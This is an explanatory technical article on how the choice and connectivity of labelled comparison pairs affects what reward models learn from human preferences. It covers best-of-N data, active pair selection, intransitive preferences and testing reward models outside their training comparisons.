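Here Δf is the margin that *f* gives to a pair. The numerator measures how much two reward functions disagree about the training pairs. The denominator measures how much they disagree about the test responses, using the variance of their difference across the test responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. A degree near zero means two reward functions can fit the training comparisons almost equally well and still rank the test responses differently.

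For the six responses with only within-group comparisons, let *f* be the true rewards and let *g* be the same rewards with 6 added for every B response. They give the same reward difference for every training pair, so the numerator is 0. The value of *g* − *f* is 0 for three responses and 6 for the other three, so its variance is 9. The ratio is 0/9, so the degree is zero.

If *H* is a table of scores for *m* responses and the test weights them equally, the degree is *m* times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. If labellers compare A3 with B1 in one comparison out of ten and spread the rest evenly over the within-group pairs, the eigenvalue rises from 0 to 0.05 and the degree rises to 0.3. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all 15 pairs gives a degree of 2.4, the highest possible for six responses.

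For linear rewards, the degree is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix,

λ = λ_min( Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2) ),

where Σ_P is the matrix that Zhu and colleagues use, taken over the comparison distribution, and Σ_Q is the covariance of the features among the test responses. Multiplying by Σ_Q^(−1/2) on both sides rescales the features so that every combination of them varies equally in the test. The smallest eigenvalue then belongs to the combination that varies least in the training pairs. In the example, that could be "is long" or the number of correct statements minus the confidence score, and for either the value is zero.

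To quantify the objection about generalisation, suppose the long answers are thin and the model's only feature is the number of correct statements. The squared difference in that feature averages 2 over the within-group pairs, and the feature's variance among the six responses is 2.92, so the degree is 0.69 even though no comparison links the groups. Adding "is long" as a feature lowers the degree to 0. A limited model can generalise across a gap because it cannot represent the alternatives. Letting a model represent more functions can lower the degree but never raise it.

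Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the test margins is at most a constant times *K*/λ. *K* depends on how flexible the model is and shrinks as labels are added, typically in proportion to one over the square root of their number. In that case, a developer would need about four times as many labels to make up for halving the degree λ. Their bound on accuracy holds for any *k* above zero. The share of test pairs in the right order is at least the share with a true margin of *k* or more, minus a constant times *K*/(k²λ). Raising *k* shrinks the subtracted term, but fewer pairs have margins that wide.

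### Connectivity and accuracy in experiments

To test the theory, Pukdee and colleagues reused their 16 synthetic items, keeping the true rewards fixed and changing which items supplied the rejected responses. Nearly all the rejected responses came from the lowest-scoring items at one extreme and from the highest-scoring items at the other. This also changed which items supplied the preferred responses, so at either extreme a few items appeared in most comparisons.

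There is no simple formula for the degree of a neural network, so the researchers estimated it by training two networks together to agree on the training pairs and disagree as much as possible on the test responses. The degree was highest, at 3.97, when the rejected responses leaned slightly towards low-scoring items. It fell to 0.03 at the low-scoring extreme and to 0.006 at the high-scoring one. Repeated estimates mostly stayed within a few per cent of each other in the middle of the range but varied much more at the extremes.

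Low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. The degree describes the two reward functions that are hardest to tell apart, and the true reward may not be one of them. High connectivity also does not widen narrow margins. When Pukdee and colleagues chose the comparison distribution to maximise the degree, accuracy improved where they had scaled the true rewards up and the margins were wide, but not where the margins were narrow. The method also needs the true rewards as an input, so nobody can apply it directly to human preferences.

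They then computed the degree for four real datasets. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, and PKU-SafeRLHF both emphasise safety. SHP comes from votes on Reddit comments, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each dataset, using fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They tested all four rewards on held-out UltraFeedback pairs labelled by another reward model.

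| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity degree (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins and the highest connectivity, and it beats both safety datasets in accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues take this as evidence that connectivity explains differences in accuracy that margins don't. They attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its wider margins. PKU-SafeRLHF does not fit the pattern. Under the theory, HH-RLHF should have higher accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF, because its connectivity is about four times as high and its margins are slightly wider. But PKU-SafeRLHF's accuracy is 0.8 percentage points higher, a difference about the size of the random variation between training runs, so the two datasets are better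 treated as tied.

Four datasets are too few to separate the two explanatory factors from each other or from similarity of subject. The margins also come from the learned reward, so they depend partly on how long training ran and how strongly it regularized the weights. The degrees are hard to interpret on their own. By the formula for test pairs, a training set with the same distribution as the test set should have a degree of 1, but UltraFeedback has less than 0.001 against its own test set. Sampling error may explain part of this, since the smallest of thousands of estimated eigenvalues tends to be too low. The degrees may be useful for comparing datasets on the same features and the same test, but they don't provide a threshold above which a dataset is safe.

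The linear version is still the practical one for a developer, because it needs only the features of the training and test pairs. Pukdee and colleagues suggest it as a proxy for the full network. Fine-tuning the whole network adds reward functions to *H*, so the true degree can only be equal or lower. A very low value is therefore a reason to doubt the reward model, but coverage isn't proven by a high one.

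### Three steps against three steps

An undetermined weight spoiled an experiment in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). People watched a delivery vehicle move around a grid. Each move used fuel, reaching the destination earned a large reward, and hitting a sheep ended the trip with a penalty. They compared segments of three moves each. The researchers wanted to know which of two assumptions better described people's choices. The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. The researchers' alternative was that people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning that its moves come closer to the best available ones.

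The first batch of pairs was chosen to cover a wide range of reward sums and to include many cases where the two assumptions disagree. That batch supplied 1,437 of the final 1,812 preferences. But the two segments in a pair always had the same number of steps before the trip ended. Policies were scored on a scale where a vehicle moving at random gets 0 and an optimal one gets 1. The reward learned by assuming that preferences depend on reward sums produced a policy that scored −12.7. Assuming instead that they depend on regret, with the same labels, produced a policy that scored 0.999.

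A constant reward per step cancels just as the offset of a disjoint group does. If every step earns an extra *c*, both three-step segments gain 3*c* and the loss doesn't change. But whole trips differ in length, so a 20-step trip gains 10*c* more than a 10-step trip. Suppose the true reward is −1 for an ordinary move and 50 for a delivery. If *c* is 2, an ordinary move earns 1 and a delivery earns 52. The best policy is then to keep driving and never deliver, because a delivery ends the trip and no more reward follows. The number of steps is a feature that never differed within a compared pair, just like "is long".

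The regret assumption avoids the problem because the best available move depends on *c*. A detour is a mistake if each step uses fuel, but not if each step earns money. A preference for the direct route therefore gives information about *c*, provided that people judge segments by their regret.

Knox and colleagues suspected the cause before they had fully worked it out, and collected a second batch with two new kinds of pair. One kind compared a segment that ended the trip with one that did not. The other compared segments that ended at different times, with the reward after the end fixed at zero. When they later removed only the pairs in which a segment ended early, the score for the sum-based reward returned to −12.7. With those pairs included and the data split into five or ten parts, both assumptions led to near-optimal policies in every trial.

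Fixing the reward after the end at zero is itself an assumption. If a delivery frees the vehicle for another profitable job, people may see value in the time afterwards. Knox and colleagues point out that earlier projects set the constant by normalising the rewards or by regularisation, without discussing what this assumed about people's preferences.

### What the base model contributes

The features in a language reward model come mostly from its base model, the language model from which training starts. How the reward is computed from that model also matters. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare two designs that can share the same base model, preference data and loss. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the hidden features, as in InstructGPT. An implicit reward model uses the language model's own probabilities.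 Its reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability before training.

In Razin and colleagues' analysis, how a label affects the rewards of other responses depends on the reward model's design. In the explicit design, the effect depends mainly on how similar the responses' hidden features are, so when a preferred response's reward rises, a paraphrase's reward usually rises too. In the implicit design, the effect depends more on the exact words, and a paraphrase's reward may stay the same or even fall. Razin and colleagues trained both designs on UltraFeedback from six base models with roughly one to eight billion parameters. The explicit models were more robust when the test responses were paraphrases or translations. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did about as well or better. So neither design fills gaps better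 in general, and a developer cannot predict the result from the labels alone.

If the explicit design generalises through the base model's features, two base models should fill the same gaps differently. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave the models 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had compared a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model ranked variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one ranked "Freedom" highest.

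The larger comparison showed the same tendency. Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", more than Gemma-based models did, and favoured words about relationships, such as "friends", less. The ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included an average of five relationship words and no achievement words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words, so relationship words were still more common in both families. The effect was medium-sized.

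Different developers had trained these models on different data, which could have produced the pattern. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the two base models, using the same data and settings for both, and repeated this with different sources and amounts of data. The difference reappeared and was, in their words, "surprisingly durable". They also found it in the probabilities of the pretrained models, before any preference training. One-word answers to such questions are probably rare in preference datasets, so the test shows how a reward model scores responses where labels give little guidance. It doesn't measure how differently the two families would rank two ordinary responses to an ordinary request.

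*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that reward models ranked full responses from their own base model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on preference data for Tulu, a family of openly documented language models, also favoured Tulu's responses more than those trained on other data did. But the preference for the base model's responses remained when the reward models were separated by training data. If labellers compare responses from two language models only within each model's own outputs, the comparisons leave the reward offset between the two models undetermined. The reward model may therefore favour whichever of them shares its base.

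## Choosing the responses and the pairs to label

The base model can set the distance between two groups of responses only where the labels don't determine it. Comparisons that link the groups would determine that distance, but labels cost money, so a developer has to decide how many of these comparisons to collect and which responses they should link.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives two bounds that help, for *d* responses and *n* comparisons planned in advance. One concerns the margins of the compared pairs. Their mean squared error, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compared it, is at most

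C · d / n,

where *C* is a constant that depends on the noise in the labels and the largest allowed reward. This holds for any connected graph. The other bound concerns the rewards themselves. Their total squared error is at most

C′ · d / (λ₂ n),

where *C′* is another such constant and λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. A developer who tests the reward model on new pairs of the same kinds as the labelled ones measures only the error in the first bound, so a badly linked dataset can pass that test as easily as a well linked one.

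The eigenvalue can't exceed 2/(*d* − 1), which it reaches when labellers compare every pair equally often. The table applies the bound to the six responses in groups A and B, assuming labellers compare each listed pair equally often.

| Pairs compared | λ₂ | Labels needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 pairs | 0.40 | 1 × |
| Every A with every B (9 pairs) | 0.33 | 1.2 × |
| One response with each of the others (5 pairs) | 0.20 | 2 × |
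| All within-group pairs and one link (7 pairs) | 0.06 | 6.4 × |
| A chain from A1 to B3 (5 pairs) | 0.05 | 7.5 × |
| Within-group pairs only (6 pairs) | 0 | No number is enough |

Comparing only across the groups does almost as well as comparing everything, because two A responses compared with the same B responses are also linked to each other through them. A single link does badly because only one label in seven helps estimate the distance between the groups. These differences grow with the number of responses. For the first three patterns, the total squared error scales as *d*²/*n*. For the single link and the chain, the worst-case error scales at a rate between *d*³/*n* and *d*⁴/*n*.

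The bound may overstate how many labels a single link needs. If labellers reported noisy numerical margins, the error would be proportional to the sum of 1/λ over all the nonzero eigenvalues, and the researchers conjecture that the same is true of comparisons. By that measure, the single link in the table would need about twice as many labels as comparing all pairs, not six times as many.

They also tried five graph shapes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where 140 workers per task judged the areas of circles, people's ages or the distances between cities. Comparing all pairs generally gave the lowest error, and the chain-shaped graph gave the highest. In a separate experiment, the researchers had to exclude the age task from their estimates because the pairs compared formed a disconnected graph.

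Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, since 100 responses form 4,950 pairs. If the compared pairs form an expander, a sparse graph without bottlenecks, the error grows at the same rate as when every pair is compared, even though each response is compared with only a few others. A few hundred well-spread pairs would be enough to build an expander for 100 responses.

### Links between responses of similar reward

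The eigenvalue weights all links equally, but some pairs provide much more information per label than others. Suppose labellers have compared the pairs within A and within B so often that the developer knows every within-group difference exactly, and only the offset between the groups is unknown. If labellers prefer the better response in a linking pair with probability *p*, *n* labels on that pair estimate the offset with a standard error of about 1 / √(*n p*(1 − *p*)).

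| Linking comparisons | True gap | Better response wins | Standard error after 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 with B1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| All nine cross pairs, equally often | 1 to 5 | 73% to 99.3% | 0.39 |
| A1 with B3 | 5 | 99.3% | 1.2 |

Comparing A1 with B3 would take about 30 times as many labels as comparing A3 with B1 to reach the same precision. The figure of 1.2 is also optimistic, because it assumes B3 wins occasionally. About half the time (0.9933¹⁰⁰ is 0.51), all 100 labels favour A1 and the estimated distance is infinite.

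Unanimous labels still provide some information, because a hundred wins out of a hundred rule out a margin below about 3.5 with 95% confidence. Group B's offset therefore can't be more than about 1.5, which excludes the offset of 6 in the earlier example. An infinite distance between the groups doesn't harm the ranking here, because every A is better than every B. If the groups overlapped, it would put the good B responses below the bad A responses.

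Links should therefore join responses of similar reward, but a developer doesn't know in advance which responses those are. One solution is to spread a first batch of labels over many cross pairs, then use the rest on pairs where the labellers were divided. Using several such pairs is safer than repeating one, because if the only pair were A3 and B1, a peculiarity of either response would distort the distance between the whole groups.

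### Where the responses come from

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) write in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that the most common source of responses for labellers to compare is a single model. If that model is the current policy, the reward model will have to score responses like these when optimisation begins. They also tend to be close in reward, which makes each label informative. But the policy may almost never write a blunt refusal or a very long answer, so comparisons won't link such responses to the others until optimisation makes them common.

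Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe two usual ways to get a more varied pair: sampling one model under different settings or using two models. A second model can supply styles that the policy lacks. But if labellers compare each model's responses only with responses from the same model, as with the older and the newer model, the labels don't show how the two models compare. Always pairing a strong model with a weak one links them, but if the strong one nearly always wins, the labels give little idea of how much better it is, and labellers never compare two good answers.

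People can write better answers than any available model, for example in a specialist field, but these answers are expensive and therefore rare. If a developer saves money by assuming that the human answer always wins, no label limits how high its reward can go, and the reward model may learn to reward any sign of human authorship, such as a casual tone. Labellers should compare human answers with good model answers without knowing which is which, so that the human answers sometimes lose.

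A labeller can also edit a rejected answer, for instance by correcting one false statement. The two versions then differ only in that statement, so the label isolates its effect, as in the earlier comparison of two equally accurate answers with different degrees of confidence. However, each original and its edited version form a group of two that isn't compared with any other answers. If both are long, the reward model can't learn about length from comparing them. Comparing the edited answer with one from outside the group would link the group to other answers.

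### Pairs from the best of N candidates

Many datasets come from best-of-N sampling. The developer draws *N* candidates from a pool of responses, usually all from one model, and a labeller or another reward model picks the best as the preferred response. The rejected response is either a random pick from the remaining candidates or the worst of them. With *N* = 2, this is an ordinary comparison of two samples.

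A larger *N* produces a better preferred response, so one might expect better data. Pukdee and colleagues show that this intuition is incomplete. They begin with a simplified version in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the pool, independent of the candidates, so that it can sometimes be better than the preferred one. The Bradley-Terry model then fits exactly, and the learned reward of a response *y* is

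r(y) = log( P_best(y) / P(y) ), with P_best(y) = F(y)^N − (F(y) − P(y))^N,

plus a constant for each prompt. *P(y)* is the probability of drawing *y* from the pool, and *F(y)* is the probability of drawing a response with a true reward no higher than *y*'s. This learned reward always has the same order as the true one, but its margins depend on *N* and on the pool. If the six responses are equally likely in the pool, neighbouring responses have these margins:

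| Pair | True margin | Learned margin, N = 2 | Learned margin, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.38 |
| A3 and B1 | 1 | 0.34 | 2.24 |
| B2 and B3 | 1 | 1.10 | 5.54 |

Increasing *N* widens all the margins, so the reward model can make larger errors without reversing a pair. It also concentrates the comparisons on fewer pairs. As *N* rises from 2 to 8, the share of comparisons that include A1 rises from 44% to 81%, and the share between two B responses falls from 10% to 0.16%. As *N* grows further, the graph approaches a star, with the best response at its centre and a line to each of the others.

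When the rejected response is instead the worst of its own *N* draws, the comparisons concentrate on the best and worst responses, A1 and B3, as *N* grows. This pair makes up 11% of the comparisons at *N* = 2 and 59% at *N* = 8. In the limit, the graph has only this link, leaving the four responses in between unconnected.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* counts the star, listed in the table at the start of this section, among the best graph shapes when rewards stay within a fixed range. In the six-response example, λ₂ falls only from 0.26 at *N* = 2 to 0.20 at *N* = 8. A more serious problem is that the response at the centre almost always wins. To rank B2 against B3, the data must show how often each is picked as the best. With eight draws, B2 is picked in about one set in 6,600 and B3 in about one in 1.7 million, so the reward model learns that both are poor but not which is worse.

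Pukdee and colleagues prove an accuracy bound with an error term proportional to 1/(*N*²λ), where λ is the connectivity degree from the previous section. A larger *N* therefore helps only if λ falls more slowly than *N*² rises. The error term also shrinks as labels are added, so the wider margins matter most when there are few labels.

Their experiment used the same kind of synthetic data as before and the simplified version of best-of-N sampling, and its results followed this pattern. With few training triplets (each a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one), a larger *N* gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more triplets, *N* = 2 matched or beat every larger value. At 131,072 triplets, it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than *N* = 8.

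The researchers then sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used another reward model as the labeller. Larger *N* again helped when there were few triplets. With more triplets, *N* = 2 caught up but, unlike in the synthetic test, did not move ahead. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity mattered less because this test, unlike the synthetic one, did not weight all responses equally. Another reason may be that real responses hardly ever repeat, so a star can exist only between kinds of response, and the network may generalise well enough from one kind to another.

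They recommend a large *N* when labels are scarce and a small one when labels are cheap. On UltraFeedback, 2,048 triplets with *N* = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 triplets with *N* = 2, but needed 32,768 generated responses instead of 16,384.

Whether this saves any labelling depends on how hard it is to find the best of 16 responses. A knockout tournament among 16 responses has 15 matches, so 2,048 triplets would require 30,720 human judgements, almost four times the 8,192 at *N* = 2. Pukdee and colleagues give the number of comparisons as log₂ *N*, which would be 4, but that is the number of rounds. The advice makes sense for images, where a labeller can pick the best of 16 at a glance, but it makes much less sense for long texts. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* cites a recommendation to offer people no more than seven options at once.

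A developer who does run a tournament should keep all its matches, because the 15 results connect all 16 responses, while a single triplet uses only two of them.

### Changing the pool of candidates

The pool also affects the margins. In the simplified version, the margin between *y* and *y′* is *N* · log(F(y)/F(y′)) plus a term that stays bounded as *N* grows. The margin therefore widens faster when more of the pool lies between the two responses. Each additional candidate adds about 0.12 to the margin if *F* is 0.9 for one response and 0.8 for the other, and about 0.59 if the values are 0.9 and 0.5. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should fill the pool with responses between the ones they most need to tell apart.

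To test this, they drew responses from a model and accepted 20% of them unconditionally. They accepted the rest only if their scores fell inside a chosen 30-percentile band, to make responses from that band more common, or only if their scores fell outside it, to make them rarer. They then trained reward models on 512 best-of-4 pairs from each modified pool, picking the rejected response in each pair at random.

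On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring responses from around the 15th percentile improved accuracy most clearly. Removing them lowered accuracy, and adding responses from around the 85th percentile lowered it substantially. This matches the prediction for safety, where a reward model has to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, with mediocre answers in between.

For reasoning, Pukdee and colleagues had recommended a pool rich in nearly correct solutions. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose when they removed middle-scoring responses and fell when they added high-scoring ones. They point out that the model was already strong. Its responses scored around 25, as high as the correct answers in the test, while the incorrect answers averaged about 15, so a middle-scoring response in this pool no longer fell between right and wrong. On UltraFeedback's general instructions,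 adding middle-to-high responses also lowered accuracy and removing them raised it. They infer that such a pool should be spread out rather than concentrated.

The safety result supports the rule best, because it follows from the advice without further explanation. The other two results show that a developer has to compare the pool's scores with those of the responses that matter before deciding what to add. This comparison requires a reward model that already gives reasonable scores. On GSM8K, the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped so much that Pukdee and colleagues kept only test pairs in which the correct answer outscored the incorrect one by at least 2.

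### Answers that share a beginning

Developers can also control how the candidates relate to each other. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes generating the answers to a prompt as a tree. The model writes a complete answer, then returns to points along it and writes different continuations. Each path from root to leaf is an answer, and answers on neighbouring branches share their opening text. Labellers compare randomly drawn pairs of answers. In a tree that splits in two at each of three levels, three-sevenths of the possible pairs share at least their first segment, and the rest contain one answer from each main branch.

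Qiu and colleagues analyse such data with a graph in which some lines join compared responses, as in the comparison graph, and others join responses that the base model already treats as similar. The uncertainty about a pair's margin is the total variance along the best path between its two responses. A reward model can therefore relate responses within a cluster through their similarity, and responses in different clusters through a comparison that links them.

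They compare the tree with the usual method, which generates every answer independently. In theory, the tree does better when responses are very diverse and the variance along the similarity lines stays large, which they associate with limited preference data. If that variance shrinks towards zero, independent answers do better. In the remaining cases the two methods tie. Where the tree does better, its advantage grows slowly, roughly as a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size. For 20,000 pairs and a mid-range value of the diversity parameter, the formula puts the advantage at a factor of about 1.4, leaving out unknown constants.

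The experiments used about 20,000 pairs per dataset and policies with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the final responses.

| Task | Tree beats independent answers | Tree beats starting policy | Independent answers beat starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (HH-RLHF) | 74% | 78% | 72% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| Dialogue summaries (DialogSum) | 58% | 66% | 58% |

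The tree's average win rate over independent answers is 65%. Qiu and colleagues changed how the answers were labelled as well as how they were generated. When two answers shared a beginning, the researchers moved it into the context so that GPT-4 would concentrate on the part that differed. They say that the improvement comes "for free", since only the generation of the answers has to change, but more accurate labels may also have contributed. If so, a developer could get some of the benefit by highlighting the differences between any two similar answers.

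### Letting earlier labels guide the next ones

All these methods fix the pairs before labelling starts. In active selection, the results so far determine which pair comes next. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the labeller much of the choice. Its interface arranges videos of a simulated robot in a hierarchy of similar behaviours and shows which comparisons the labeller has already made. The labeller picks two groups of videos and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. An algorithm suggests groups to compare, but the labeller can ignore its suggestions.

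In a simulation study on six robotics tasks, policies trained this way achieved 69.34% higher returns (total rewards) than policies trained with ordinary pairwise comparisons. In a separate evaluation, experts gave 86.7% more preferences with the new interface. Two clusters that nobody has compared have no line between them in the display, so the missing link is visible. However, a judgement about two groups doesn't show the order within each group. Group judgements would also be less reliable for long texts, which labellers can't take in at a glance.

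Zhao and Jun leave the choice to an algorithm. They assume a linear reward and a fixed set of pairs, and aim to get the order right in every pair with as few labels as possible. For each pair, the algorithm keeps an estimated margin and a confidence interval around it. Many earlier methods label the pairs with the widest intervals. Zhao and Jun argue that this wastes labels. If one margin is 3 ± 1.5 and another is 0.2 ± 0.6, the first has the wider interval, but its order is already clear. Their simpler algorithm always labels the pair with the highest value of

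half-width of the interval − |estimated margin|,

which is −1.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second.

Zhao and Jun illustrate the saving with *d* unrelated pairs, where one has a small margin ε and the rest have a margin of 1. A rule based only on the width of the intervals needs on the order of *d*/ε² labels, while theirs needs *d* + 1/ε². With 1,000 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 labels against 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The example favours their rule because only one pair is hard. If all 1,000 margins were 0.1, both rules would need about 100,000 labels. Zhao and Jun also report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets.

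It is also debatable whether near-ties deserve so much effort. When the margin is 0.1, labellers pick the better response only 52.5% of the time, and a policy that picks the worse one loses only 0.1 of true reward. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not just identify the best one. A developer who mainly wants a good policy might stop labelling a pair once its margin is clearly small.

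Their preference for near-ties seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that reward models learned little from pairs of middle-ranked responses. In a linear model, however, a label's information about a feature's weight is

p(1 − p) · d_k²,

where *d_k* is again the difference in that feature between the two responses. The first factor is largest when the rewards are equal, and the second when the responses differ greatly in the feature. Two middling answers from one model to one prompt may be close in reward but also similar in everything else, so the label teaches little. The most useful pairs are close in reward and far apart in their features. A3 and B1 are such a pair, since one is short, the other is long, and their rewards differ by only 1.

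Active selection can also find missing links between groups of responses. If no labeled pair so far has differed in the feature "is long", the interval for a pair of one short and one long answer has no upper limit, and the algorithm will choose that pair first. This works only if the candidate pairs include such a pair and the features distinguish the two groups. Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm, which has the stronger guarantee, also has to collect a second set of labels for the pairs it selected, because its confidence interval is valid only if the choice of pairs didn't depend on the labels.

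### Preferences that fit no single score

So far, choosing better pairs has reduced the number of labels needed to reach the same true reward. If no single score fits the labellers' preferences, the choice of pairs also determines which reward the model learns, however many labels there are.

Suppose a third of the labellers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each labeller is perfectly consistent. Yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. With unlimited labels, the Bradley-Terry model gives these rewards, with the lowest set to 0:

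| Pairs compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B–C and C–A | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| C–A and A–B | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the model fits every compared pair exactly and the comparison graph is connected, so the developer can't see a problem in the data. But the highest-scoring response depends entirely on which pair the developer left out. In the first row, the model predicts that 80% of labellers prefer A to C, when only 33% do.

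Adding a few comparisons of the missing pair doesn't correct this. If 45% of the comparisons are between A and B, 45% between B and C, and 10% between C and A, the best fit still scores A 0.73 higher than C and predicts that 68% of labellers prefer A. More labels in the same proportions would not change the result. To notice that the model fits the C–A labels badly, the developer would have to look at those labels separately.

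Best-of-*N* data can fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model even when a true reward exists. If the rejected response comes from the same set of candidates and the labeller always picks the best, the better response wins every comparison. As with other one-sided labels, the fitted reward then depends on how often each pair occurs and on what limits the size of the rewards. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the size of the rewards is limited, the fit approaches that of the simplified version as *N* grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/(*N* − 1) when the rejected response is random, and exponentially when it is the worst candidate.

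The developer can instead give up the single score and train a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses together and returns the probability that labellers prefer one response to the other. It can represent all three two-thirds majorities at once. If the model is flexible enough and has unlimited labels, it learns the correct probability for every compared pair, so the proportions in which the developer collected the pairs no longer affect what it learns.

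The choice of pairs to label still affects how well a pairwise model predicts preferences for pairs that nobody compared. A Bradley-Terry model can work out A's margin over C from their comparisons with B, but a pairwise model doesn't give each response a reward, so it must generalise from similar pairs. A pairwise model is also harder to optimise against. Comparing 16 responses with one another takes 120 evaluations, whereas a reward model needs only 16 to score them all. In the example, no response beats both of the others, so the developer would need a different goal, such as a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. That policy would give each of the three responses a probability of one third.

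## Testing the reward model outside its own comparisons

Developers usually test a reward model on labelled pairs that they set aside before training. Its accuracy is the share of these pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher reward. The dataset for the six responses in groups A and B contains only within-group pairs, so the held-out pairs are all within-group too. The reward model that adds 6 to every B reward orders all of them correctly, so its accuracy on them is 100%, but its accuracy over all 15 possible pairs of the six responses is 40%.

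Real labels are noisier. If labellers choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, they pick the better response in 78% of the within-group comparisons. The true reward and the reward with the offset would therefore both score about 78% on held-out labels, and a larger held-out set would only make that estimate more precise.

Measuring distances instead of order doesn't solve the problem. Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson Distance Correlation, which compares the sizes of the learned and true margins, regardless of direction. A value of 1 means the distances are correct apart from a common scale factor, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about them. For the reward model with the offset, the correlation is 1 on the within-group pairs and −0.03 over all 15 pairs.

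Held-out accuracy is still worth measuring because it reveals overfitting and mistakes in the training code. But to find a missing link, a developer needs test pairs of a kind that the training data lacks.

### Pairs drawn across the groups

The most direct test uses linking comparisons that the developer keeps out of training. If labellers compare all nine cross pairs equally often, they pick the better response 92% of the time. The true reward would agree with 92% of these labels and the reward model with an offset of 6 would agree with 8%, so twenty labels are enough to tell the two apart.

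A smaller offset is harder to notice. With an offset of 1.5, accuracy on cross pairs is 87%, which a developer who doesn't know the ceiling is 92% would probably accept. Comparing the predicted probabilities with the labels makes the offset easier to notice. The reward model gives A3 a 38% chance of beating B1, while labellers choose A3 73% of the time.

Developers should also report accuracy on cross pairs separately. If only 5% of the pairs in a test set are cross pairs, even an offset of 6 lowers overall accuracy by just 4 percentage points.

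The cross pairs need to include cases where each group wins. If the short answer is better in every pair, a reward model can pass the test just by giving shorter answers higher scores. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fault in the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. People wrote the correct solutions, which averaged 219 tokens (words or word fragments), while a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the incorrect ones, which tended to be long. A reward model could therefore score well by preferring short answers.

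Like the coarser comparison graph, this test finds gaps only between groups that the developer has thought of.

### Pairs from the policy that developers will optimise

A developer can sample two responses to each prompt from the reference policy and ask labellers to compare them. This produces comparisons between whatever groups appear in the policy's responses, so the developer doesn't have to name the groups. If all six responses are equally likely, 60% of the pairs of different responses contain one A and one B.

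But if B responses make up only 1% of the policy's output, only about 2% of the pairs compare a B response with a non-B response. A test of 200 pairs would include about four of these, too few to affect the result much.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether accuracy is more informative when measured on responses from the policy itself. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B, each on data with a different share of labels flipped at random. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers optimised policies with best-of-N sampling and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). They then measured each policy's regret, which is how far the gain in true reward from optimising the learned reward falls short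 of the gain from optimising the true reward directly.

Wen and colleagues replaced the responses in RewardBench with responses from the policy. This lowered the rank correlation between accuracy and regret from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N, but raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. They conclude that a test may not need responses from the policy. However, their reward models differed in label noise, not in which kinds of response labellers had compared, so the experiment gives little evidence about missing links.

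### Density ratios and the best of N

Optimisation makes some responses more common, and the density ratio measures by how much. For a prompt *x* and response *y*, it is

π(y | x) / μ(y | x),

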